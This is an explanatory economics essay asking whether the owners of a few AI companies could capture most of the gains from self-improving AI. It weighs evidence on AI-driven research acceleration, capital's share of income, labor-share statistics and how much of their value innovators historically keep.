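# Whether a Few Owners of AI Capital Could Capture the Gains from Self-Improving AI

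## The question and the economics it rests on

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. If the process went far enough, machines could do most of the work that people now do for pay, and the income from that work would go to whoever owns the machines. Economists use *capital* to mean everything productive other than human labor, including machines, chips, buildings, software and patents. A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so one worry is that those companies' owners could end up with most of the economy's income.

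A common reply to the worry that a few owners could capture the gains from AI is that this cannot go far, because businesses need customers and the very rich (roughly the wealthiest 0.01% of households) spend little of what they earn. The worry and the reply each depend on several claims that could be true or false independently of one another.

### How far AI already does AI research

Research at an AI company runs in a cycle. Someone has an idea for a better training method, writes the code, tries it on a small model, studies the result and puts the ideas that survive into the next large model. AI systems now do a good deal of this. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, argued that this implies coding agents alone make individual researchers there more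 than twice as productive. (METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.)

More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, so METR tried to measure progress directly. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. Outsiders can therefore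 partly check the faster pace, but have little way to check the 80% figure.

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more. (Cotra is at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose better methods supplied half of the earlier growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Then methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and chips to run experiments on. If the two matter equally and the number of chips stays fixed, the flow of new methods rises with the square root of labor, so doubling the flow takes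 four times the labor and tripling it takes nine. The labor required also rises over time because researchers find the easy ideas first. Cotra estimates a labor speed-up of perhaps 10 times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally put theirs at about 12 times.

None of this yet amounts to a self-sustaining loop, in which each round of improvement speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. Anthropic has a formal threshold for something weaker, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. The company said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) similarly finds it plausible that the models of mid-July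 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

There is a more ordinary explanation. In a comment on the METR report, added to the running page *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI doing the research, because coding agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models show a jump of about the same size in late 2025.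 Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time gain a year later. The public data fit this explanation about as well as they fit METR's.

### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has released a different kind of evidence. Developers begin training a language model with *pretraining*, which uses an enormous body of text to train the model to predict the next word or word fragment. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of the phrase "I really like", followed by "chocolate". The model assigns a probability to "chocolate", as it does to each word that actually comes next in a test text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the right word a probability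 of about 37%, while a loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 47%.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of these losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives some of the figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

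Two days later METR published a calculation from the same data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. In terms of the chocolate example, the typical probability of the right word used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17%. The fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model.

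The factor of seven is uncertain. The steep line covers less than a year, and according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. Anthropic has since published its own curve, which also steepens in 2026 but less clearly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into fragments. He also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

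Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models became far more capable. By contrast, Techkoll reports that two broad indexes of capability show no break in 2026 to match the one in the loss.

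A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. That would produce a sharp bend even if AI did none of the research. The loss data can show that pretraining sped up at one company, but not that AI caused it. The partly redacted Anthropic assessment is still the better evidence for that. The pace matters for the division of income whatever its cause, because it determines how soon machines can do paid work and how long wages, ownership and taxes have to adjust.

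### Income, spending and an economy of 100 units

Two pieces of accounting underlie everything that follows. Everything an economy produces becomes somebody's income, and that income is either pay for work or a return to owners:

income = wages + capital income

Wages here include salaries and benefits, and capital income includes profits, interest and rent. The *labor share* is the fraction of total income that goes to wages, and the *capital share* is the fraction that goes to capital income. According to the economist Trammell in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the capital share in rich countries has historically moved between 20% and 40%.

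Somebody also has to buy whatever the economy produces, and national accountants sort the buyers into four groups:

output = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

*Investment* here means buying newly made productive things, such as machines, data centers or software. Buying shares from another investor does not count, because nothing new is made.

Take an economy that produces 100 units, and leave out government and foreign trade for the moment. Workers earn 60 and spend all of it. Owners earn 40, spend 20 and save 20. Consumption is 80, so 20 units of output still need a buyer.

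The owners now hold their savings as claims on assets, such as bank balances, bonds and shares. If an owner uses 5 units of savings to buy shares from another owner, the seller now has the 5 units, but no more output has been sold. The remaining output sells only if someone, perhaps a company borrowing the savings or issuing new shares, spends 20 on new machines and buildings. If companies order only 10, the other 10 units pile up in warehouses. Accountants record unsold stock as a form of investment, so the equation still balances, but the companies holding the stock will cut production and lay people off. Because the equation holds in both booms and slumps, it can't be used to predict which is coming.

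Putting government and trade back in adds two more outlets for savings:

private saving = investment + government deficit + net exports

A government can borrow the owners' savings and spend them. Foreigners can buy the surplus output, although this cannot work for the world as a whole.

Now suppose automation cuts wages to 10 and raises capital income to 90, while output stays at 100. If workers still spend everything and owners still spend half, consumption is 55, and investment has to rise from 20 to 45 for companies to sell everything they make. Whether investment would rise that much is one of the main points in dispute.

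### Three things an owner could capture

People who say that a few owners could "capture the gains" may be talking about the owners' share of income, wealth or consumption. Income is what the economy earns in a year, wealth is everything people own at a given moment, and consumption is the goods and services that households use.

These can differ greatly. Suppose one family in the 100-unit economy owns half the capital, which is the economy's only wealth, and spends 1 unit a year regardless of what it earns.

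| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 10 |
| Capital income | 40 | 90 |
| Total consumption | 80 | 55 |
| Investment needed to sell all output | 20 | 45 |
| The family's share of income | 20% | 45% |
| The family's share of wealth | 50% | 50% at first |
| The family's share of consumption | 1.3% | 1.8% |

Automation more than doubles the family's share of income but barely changes its share of consumption. Its share of wealth is unchanged in the first year and then rises, because the family saves 44 of its 45 units and so acquires nearly all of the 45 units of new capital. Readers worried about political power will care most about wealth, while those worried about living standards will look at consumption and at what the workers' 10 units can buy.

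### The capture argument

The argument that a few owners could take most of the gains has five premises:

1. AI that improves itself and does most work makes the economy much more productive.
2. The extra income goes to capital, and not to wages.
3. AI companies keep a large part of it, instead of losing it to competitors, suppliers and customers.
4. Few people own those companies.
5. Nothing disperses the fortunes afterwards.

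Trammell defends a broad version, starting from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell thinks Piketty was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, each unit of it earned less and wages rose. Full automation would end that correction. Once machines can make every good or a close substitute for it, and capital is plentiful, additional machines can be useful without additional workers. Economists measure how readily production can substitute capital for labor by the *elasticity of substitution*. The share of income going to the owners of robots and computers would then approach 100%.

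The fourth premise depends on the second because narrow ownership matters for the distribution of income when the thing owned earns a large share of total income. Trammell notes that two private firms grow 60% to 80% of America's carrots, but this barely affects the overall distribution because carrots account for a tiny part of income. Trammell adds that much AI wealth is arising in private companies, which ordinary savers cannot easily buy into.

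As for the fifth premise, wars, spendthrift heirs and upstart entrepreneurs have broken up old fortunes. In Trammell's view, AI could weaken all three forces. It might make the world more stable and give people firmer control over what their descendants do with an inheritance, and machines that somebody owns could do the work of entrepreneurs. Trammell thinks that unless the rich become more generous than ever before, essentially the only remedy is a global, steeply progressive tax on capital. Without one, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who save the most among the people who were richest at the transition and their heirs.

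Trammell does not need the third premise. If AI companies compete away their profits, the income could still go to the owners of chips, energy or land. The premise is needed only for the narrower claim that the gains will go to the owners of AI companies.

### The spending argument

The reply accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that income moves from workers to owners. It then runs:

1. The very rich spend little of each extra dollar they receive.
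2. Investment does not rise enough to fill the gap, and neither do government spending and exports.
3. So companies cannot sell all they could make, and their sales and profits stall.

A household's *marginal propensity to consume* is the share of an extra dollar that it spends, and *aggregate demand* is total spending on an economy's output. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Imas illustrates the argument with a parable from METR's Tom Cunningham. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners, who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and no more, which economists call satiation. When self-operating nets replace the fishers, the fishers move to the coconut groves and everyone may be better off. Then someone invents an automatic harvester, and the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units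 a day, but the owners want only 200 in total, so most of the machines stand idle and nobody has a reason to build more. Imas credits earlier versions of the idea to the writers Jaron Lanier and Martin Ford and, after working through a formal model, thinks an outright fall in output is unlikely.

The two accounting equations show why the argument reaches profits as well as sales. Leave out government and trade again, and let workers spend their whole wage. Wages then appear on both sides, as income and as spending, and cancel out:

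capital income = owners' consumption + investment

At the start of the 100-unit example, this is 40 = 20 + 20. Suppose automation lifts the capital share to 90%, owners still spend half of what they receive, and investment stays at 20, which is the simplest version of the reply's second premise. Capital income is still 40, because 40 is the only number equal to half of itself plus 20. Since those 40 units are now 90% of output, total output falls to about 44, and the owners receive no more than they did when their share was 40%.

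## Whether AI moves income from workers to capital

The capture argument and the spending argument both begin with income moving from wages to capital. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Piketty argued that this was happening long before AI, with capital's share of total income rising as rich families kept adding to their capital. Few economists dispute that the rich accumulate capital, but most rejected the idea that accumulation alone raises capital's share.

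Extra machines add little without people to operate them. Economists call capital and labor *complements* when this effect is strong enough that capital's share of income falls as machines accumulate. Owners can even earn less in total. Trammell compares this to the owners of a desert's wells digging until water is nearly free.

Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, writing in December 2025, give several reasons to think that capital and labor have been complements. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies by Knoblach and colleagues found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not readily replace labor. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labor, which would be odd if machines could already replace people. With 100 workers and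 1,000 equivalent robots, for example, making the robots 1% more efficient would gain ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient. And if machines could already multiply without workers, growth should have sped up with each advance in technology, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

Piketty's own evidence was weaker. In the middle of the 20th century, Britain and France had less capital relative to output than they had before or have now, and the capital share dipped. If capital and labor were complements, scarce capital should have earned a larger share. But governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those decades, and the economist Matthew Rognlie objected to counting housing. A house needs no workers to operate it, so it is poor evidence of whether machines do. Once Rognlie excluded housing and accounted for depreciation and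 changes in the price of capital goods, the amount of capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions in both countries, as the critics would expect.

### The capital-share formula

Economists often put numbers on this with a production function in which the elasticity of substitution is constant. Output Y comes from capital K and labor L:

Y = A [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here A is the general level of technology, α is the weight of capital in production, and ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If machines and workers each earn what the last one added to output, then

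capital income / wages = α/(1 − α) × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose owners receive a third of all income, or 50 cents for every dollar of wages, and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is 1/2, so the ratio of owners' income to wages rises by the square root of 100, or tenfold. Owners then receive $5 for every dollar of wages, or 83% of income. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to a hundredth of what it was, and owners receive half a cent for every dollar of wages, or 0.5% of income. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the exponent is zero, and owners' share stays at 33% however much capital per worker rises.

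The same function gives output and wages after the hundredfold increase:

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times the start | 2.2 times the start |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 83% | 16 times | 4 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 98% | 34 times | Unchanged |

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.92 in the United States and 0.72 in eleven other rich countries as a group. At those values, a hundredfold increase in capital would cut capital's share of income to about 25% in the United States and 8% in the other countries. The estimate for the other countries is imprecise enough that the true value could be slightly above 1.

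A low elasticity does not fully protect workers, because automation can raise the capital share even when accumulating more machines does not. Autor and Kausik interpret α as the share of tasks that capital does, which automation raises. At an elasticity of 1, accumulation has no effect on the capital share, which equals α. If machines take over enough tasks to raise α from a third to a half, the share of income going to owners rises to half. So AI could shift income to capital even if the historical estimates of the elasticity still hold.

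### Why full automation could reverse the pattern

Trammell and Patel argue that the critics' evidence comes from economies where making any product required human work at some stage.

Even products that seem highly automated still need a lot of labor. In a debate that Patel hosted in June 2026, Trammell gave the example of American computers and electronics. An assembly line may have few workers, but people also helped to make its machines and the components. Across the whole supply chain, capital receives only about 50% of the value, and that share has been very stable. A shortage of workers therefore still limits how much electronics the economy can produce, even when it adds machines.

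Full automation would remove that limit. Nobody has observed a fully automated supply chain, so the 2,419 estimates are of little use for predicting what would happen in that case. They are good evidence about the present, and will remain so for as long as people are essential somewhere in the supply chain.

### A rising share is not a share of 100%

The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will make it easy to substitute capital for labor and so raise capital's share of income. A share of 100% requires much stronger assumptions, and Albrecht sees two ways it could happen.

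One is for machines to become perfect substitutes for people, so that people no longer have even a relative advantage at any task. Albrecht says labor would then be worthless however much capital there was, but that isn't quite right in the standard model. In the last row of the table, the wage has not changed, and capital's share is 98% only because there is so much capital. Perfect substitution ties a worker's wage to the cost of a machine that does the same work, so labor becomes worthless only if that machine becomes nearly free.

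Capital's share of income could also approach 100% if workers keep earning something but capital grows without limit. Owners will keep adding machines only while the next one earns enough to cover both depreciation, the value it loses each year, and impatience, the return people require to save a dollar instead of spending it now. Albrecht puts impatience at 3% to 5% a year. For the capital share to approach 100% this way, the return on the next machine must exceed the sum of the two no matter how much capital already exists.

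Albrecht describes three scenarios. In the historical scenario, capital and labor are complements, returns fall quickly as machines accumulate, and the capital share stays around 30% to 40%. In the transition scenario, capital easily substitutes for labor and the capital share climbs to perhaps 50%, 60% or 70%, but returns eventually fall too low to justify more machines and the share levels off. In the zero-labor scenario, returns never fall that low and the share approaches 100%. Albrecht objects that Trammell and Patel go from easy substitution to the zero-labor scenario without considering the transition.

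Which of these happens depends on whether the return on new machines falls to the minimum owners will accept. With an elasticity of 2 again, suppose for illustration that a new machine at first earns 50% of its cost each year. The return falls as machines multiply, but under this formula it never drops below about 17%, a third of its starting level. If owners need only 9% (6% for depreciation and 3% for impatience), they never stop adding machines, and the labor share heads toward zero. If they need 33%, they stop once capital per worker has roughly quadrupled, and the capital share settles near 51%.

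### Why fast progress makes capital wear out sooner

Albrecht's 33% comes from an example about AI hardware. A chip might lose 5% of its value a year to physical wear. It could lose another 20 to 30 points because customers will pay less to use it once better chips come out. If total depreciation is 30% and investors require another 3% for waiting, a machine must earn 33% a year to be worth buying. The progress that lets machines replace people therefore also makes it harder for capital to grow without limit.

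Some evidence supports the 30%. Trammell cites research that found graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most AI, lose about 30% of their value a year, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5% to 10% for capital in general. But Patel pointed out in June 2026 that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, cost more than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. Better models had made each hour of computing more valuable. The increase could be due to a shortage that ends when chipmakers catch up, but it shows that older chips don't always lose value when better ones come out.

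*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) builds obsolescence into a full model of saving and investment. Depreciation starts at 6% a year and rises by up to 25 percentage points as firms automate. In a pessimistic scenario, which also includes heavy job losses, difficulty in retraining and narrow ownership, the economy ends up with less capital than it would have without automation. With stronger productivity gains, less obsolescence and broader ownership, it ends up with more. Bayraktar chose the obsolescence figure as a stress test, so the model shows that automation could shrink the capital stock, but not how likely that is.

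Albrecht's argument also has a gap, because the condition that returns must stay above 33% forever is right for a fixed technology but too strict for one that keeps improving. Old chips lose value because new ones do more for the same money, so when chips become obsolete quickly, each dollar of saving also buys more computing power than it did the year before. Owners could therefore keep adding computing power indefinitely even while the rent on each unit falls. Trammell made a related point in the debate, that the price of robots might fall so fast that a small sacrifice of consumption would buy a great many of them.

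Whether capital's share of income reaches 70% or 100% may not matter much for the capture argument. In the earlier example, workers earn 60 of the economy's 100 units. If AI triples output and capital's share rises from 40% to 70%, which is well within Albrecht's transition scenario, wages rise from 60 to 90 and capital income rises from 40 to 210. Owners then receive 170 of the 200 additional units, or 85% of the gain. Most of the gains can therefore go to owners of capital without the zero-labor scenario, which is needed only for the claim that nearly everything eventually belongs to them.

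### Services that people want from people

Machines may never be perfect substitutes for people, because customers sometimes pay specifically for a person to do the work. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that this could keep a substantial part of income flowing to workers. As machine-made goods get cheaper, people have more money left over, and they may spend it on teachers, nurses, therapists, waiters and performers. Something similar happened when food became cheap. People could only eat so much, so spending and jobs moved to other industries. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now.

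Trammell, who disagrees about the likely outcome, has given the clearest account of how this could work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, supposes that a person's satisfaction depends on machine-made goods K and human services L:

satisfaction = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

No quantity of human services can add more than 1 to this total, while machine-made goods can add up to 10. People in this example can live without human services and don't care much about them. The supply of human services stays at 1 unit per person, since the number of people is limited, while machine-made goods multiply. Prices depend on the satisfaction that one more unit would bring. With 1 unit of machine-made goods per person, about 9% of spending goes to human services. That share rises to 52% with 5 units and 99% with 10, because machine-made goods become so plentiful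 that one more is worth almost nothing.

Imas has evidence that such preferences exist. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid real money for art prints. Being the only copy raised a print's value by 44% if a human had made it, but by 21% if AI had. Starbucks tried running its cafes with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas per store. Imas also cites a study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, which attributes more than 75% of the historical shift in spending between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes rather than changes in relative prices.

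Trammell's main answer is that machines will also make things that don't exist yet, whereas the formula above treats machine-made goods as one product that people tire of. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued in the same way that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. People today still spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors came up with cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink made up over half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than 20% now, because rivals kept launching new sodas. If AI does the inventing, new products could arrive faster than people tire of the old ones.

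Time is another constraint, because a person who spends the evening at a concert can't spend it on something else. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people might skip even a free concert. Trammell similarly expects that riders who prefer a driverless taxi would not take one with a driver even if the ride were free. Some people may also never tire of accumulating capital, and their growing wealth would then go into machines rather than services.

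Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison. AI could, for example, handle a doctor's paperwork, phone calls and test results while the doctor talks to the patient. If patients will pay more to have a person in the room, the doctor still earns something from the visit. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans working in fields where this kind of personal contact matters. He claims only that the labor share won't shrink to zero, not that it will hold steady.

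Historical evidence supports Trammell on the direction of the labor share. According to Apricitas' *The Interpersonal Economy*, Americans' spending on services rose from 25% of GDP in 1950 to 45% just before COVID-19, while spending on goods fell from 40% to 25%. The labor share still fell over that period. The economist Joachim Hubmer, whom both sides cite, found that richer households spend a larger part of their budgets on labor-intensive products, but that new uses for capital outweighed this. No one knows how strong the preference for human contact will be when the alternative is much better than today's machines. Imas says that economists haven't collected the data, and Trammell acknowledges that the labor share could rise or fall.

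### Wages can rise while the labor share falls

The labor share can fall while every worker gets richer. The average wage is the labor share multiplied by output per worker:

wage = labor share × output per worker

With an elasticity of 2 in the earlier table, the labor share falls from 67% to 17%, but output per worker rises 16-fold and the wage quadruples. With perfect substitutes, output per worker rises 34-fold and the wage stays the same. So when the labor share falls, wages can rise a lot or not at all, depending on how much people still add to what the machines do.

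Autor and Kausik argue that when automation has reduced labor's share of income, it has usually still raised wages. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If the actual labor share is above that level, automation that lowers it will raise wages. They estimate that the labor share is above that level in all twelve countries they examined, and that its decline accounts for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

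The theorem is sound, but the estimates deserve caution. They depend heavily on the logarithm of capital per hour of work, which changes with the unit of money. Autor and Kausik measure capital in dollars, which makes the logarithm positive. Measuring it in thousands of dollars would make the logarithm negative and reverse the sign of the main effect. Their estimate also concerns the average wage, so some workers could lose even if it is right. Finally, Autor and Kausik assume that the labor share falls because of better technology or more capital. If the labor share falls because firms gain the power to charge higher prices, they expect wages to fall too.

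### What has happened to the labor share in the United States

American workers' share of income is at a record low on both of the main official measures, which define it differently.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the labor share by dividing a sector's compensation by the value of its output, according to *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database. The headline figure excludes farms and government. It also credits the self-employed with a wage for their own work, as WSWS (2026), a socialist news site, notes. The Bureau's first estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was 54.1%, which Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) compares with 65% in the early 1950s. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives a revised figure of 53.7%. The share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest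 level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. FRED's index of the same measure fell another 0.7% in the third quarter, which implies a share of roughly 52.4%.

The Commerce Department's measure, which covers the whole economy, divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. The share was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 below half. Corporate profits reached a record share in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Owners did not receive all of the other 50.4%, which also includes the earnings of the self-employed, some taxes, and the money needed to replace worn-out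 capital.

Autor and Kausik report a longer decline, from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. They credit these numbers to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but their chart plots labor compensation as a share of GDP from the Penn World Table, an academic dataset. The numbers cannot come from the nonfarm business series that Phillips describes, because that series peaked at 66.2% in 1960. Joining them to the 2026 figures would therefore exaggerate the fall.

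Most of the fall in the nonfarm business labor share came too early for today's AI to have caused it. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve says the decline began in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts the share at 63.9% at the beginning of 2000, and the index at FRED implies that it was about 56% in 2017. Roughly 70% of the fall up to mid-2026 had happened by 2017, five years before ChatGPT. AI may have contributed to the rest, but its effect can't be separated from other causes using the totals alone.

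Some economists doubt that the labor share has been in long decline. In the debate with Trammell, Imas mentioned a paper by Atkinson that finds no fall in the labor share under consistent accounting rules. Statisticians now count more company spending as investment, which makes both output and capital income look larger.

Housing probably explains little of the recent fall in the American labor share, though it mattered a great deal in the dispute over Piketty. The labor share also fell in the business figures, which leave out the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Trammell notes that the capital share has reached as much as 44% in nonfarm business, while the share for the whole economy is lower and has risen less. If housing were the main cause, one would expect the capital share to have risen more in the whole economy, where housing is counted.

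Markups, the ratio of companies' prices to their costs, could explain much more of the decline. If companies raise their prices by 5% relative to costs and nothing else changes, a labor share of 63.9% falls to about 60.9%. That 3-point fall is roughly a quarter of the drop between 2000 and mid-2026. Markups would have to rise by 21% to explain the whole drop. Economists disagree about how much markups have risen, and about how much of the decline came instead from technology, foreign competition, weaker unions and an aging workforce. Income from markups goes to the owners of the companies that charge them, and it lasts only as long as those companies can keep competitors from undercutting their prices.

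## How much of the gain AI companies could keep

An AI company can create a lot of value and keep little of it. Suppose a customer would pay up to $100 for a report, an AI company can write it with $9 of computing, and competition holds the price at $10. The sale creates $91 of value. The customer gets $90 of that, which economists call *consumer surplus*, and the company gets $1. AI could therefore make an economy much richer while the companies that build it earn modest profits.

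### What innovators have kept in the past

The economist William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value they created in American nonfarm business between 1948 and 2001. He counted only profits above the ordinary return on investment. Using data on productivity and profits, he estimated that innovators initially kept about 7% of the value and that competition then reduced this share by about 20% a year.

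An example shows how a 7% share in the first year becomes about 2% overall. Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society forever. The innovator makes $7 in the first year, and that profit shrinks by a fifth each year. At a discount rate of 9% (how much less people value money for each year they must wait for it), the innovator's profits are worth about 2% of the innovation's total value.

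If AI doubled world output, which is above $100 trillion a year, even 2% of the gain would be more than $2 trillion a year. Nordhaus's 2% is also an average, and some companies with strong patents or loyal customers have kept far more. It excludes ordinary returns on investment, such as the normal return on a data center, so capital's share of income could rise a lot even if companies kept only 2% of the gain beyond those returns.

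Britain's railways benefited their users more than their investors. In the 1840s investors put enormous sums into new lines, many of which competed with each other, and railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850. But passengers and shippers went on using the lines. In *Time Is Money* (2006), the economic historian Tim Leunig counted the hours that passengers saved as a major part of the railways' benefit. Railway companies could charge for only some of that benefit.

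Users of AI chatbots also seem to be getting most of the value so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would accept to give up chatbots. The answers imply a consumer surplus substantially larger than AI companies' revenue. But many people use chatbots for free, and businesses that pay for every task may get a smaller share of the value.

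### When better AI speeds up the next improvement

Most of the innovations in Nordhaus's data did little to help their owners make the next one. Self-improving AI could be different, because a company with a better model can use it to build an even better one.

Suppose AI does all the research at a company, and better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling will be harder. If it takes twice as much work as the last one, twice as many researchers finish it in the same time, and progress stays steady. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes three-quarters of the time, so a 12-month doubling is followed by one of 9 months and then one of just under 7. But if each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, it takes 50% longer, and progress slows down.

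So progress accelerates when each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of capability, measured here by how much AI work a chip can do:

growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input > 1

Researchers can estimate this ratio from history, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains. But doubling the number of researchers may not halve the time the work takes, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

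Cunningham and colleagues put the ratio at almost exactly 1, because software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. AI doesn't yet do all the research, so they also estimate how much research speeds up when models improve. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress can sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point makes research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. By the end of roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold speedup from AI, or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high but that the gain per point is rising.

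Cotra's later estimate of a tenfold speedup in labor doesn't clearly change the answer. With a fixed number of chips, that speedup raises total research effort only about threefold, or about 7% per point over the same 16 points.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more favorable estimate. It separates how much research AI gets done per unit of computing from the share of research tasks that AI can do. An explosion requires a return above 1 on each. The central estimate is 1.07 for the first (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the second (0.60 to 8.22). Both intervals include values below 1, so the data are compatible with either an explosion or progress that fizzles out.

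There are also feedback loops outside software research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which discoveries in one sector help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth becomes infinite. Real growth can't be infinite, but in the model a little automation in other sectors can make up for ideas getting harder to find. The simulation assumes the full automation of software research, which Cunningham and colleagues' figures leave in doubt.

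Even a real acceleration in AI research might be too narrow to earn much. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become extremely good at tuning algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without becoming much better at messier work. A company could then make rapid progress in AI research and still have little new to offer a hospital or a law firm. Some of the gains from tuning algorithms are also limited. For example, software that already uses a chip at 50% of its potential can become at most twice as fast.

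### What a six-month lead is worth

If the acceleration does reach useful work, a lead of a few months becomes much more valuable. Suppose one company is always six months ahead of its rivals. If capability doubles every six months, its model is twice as capable as theirs. If capability doubles every month, the same lead amounts to six doublings, which makes its model 64 times as capable.

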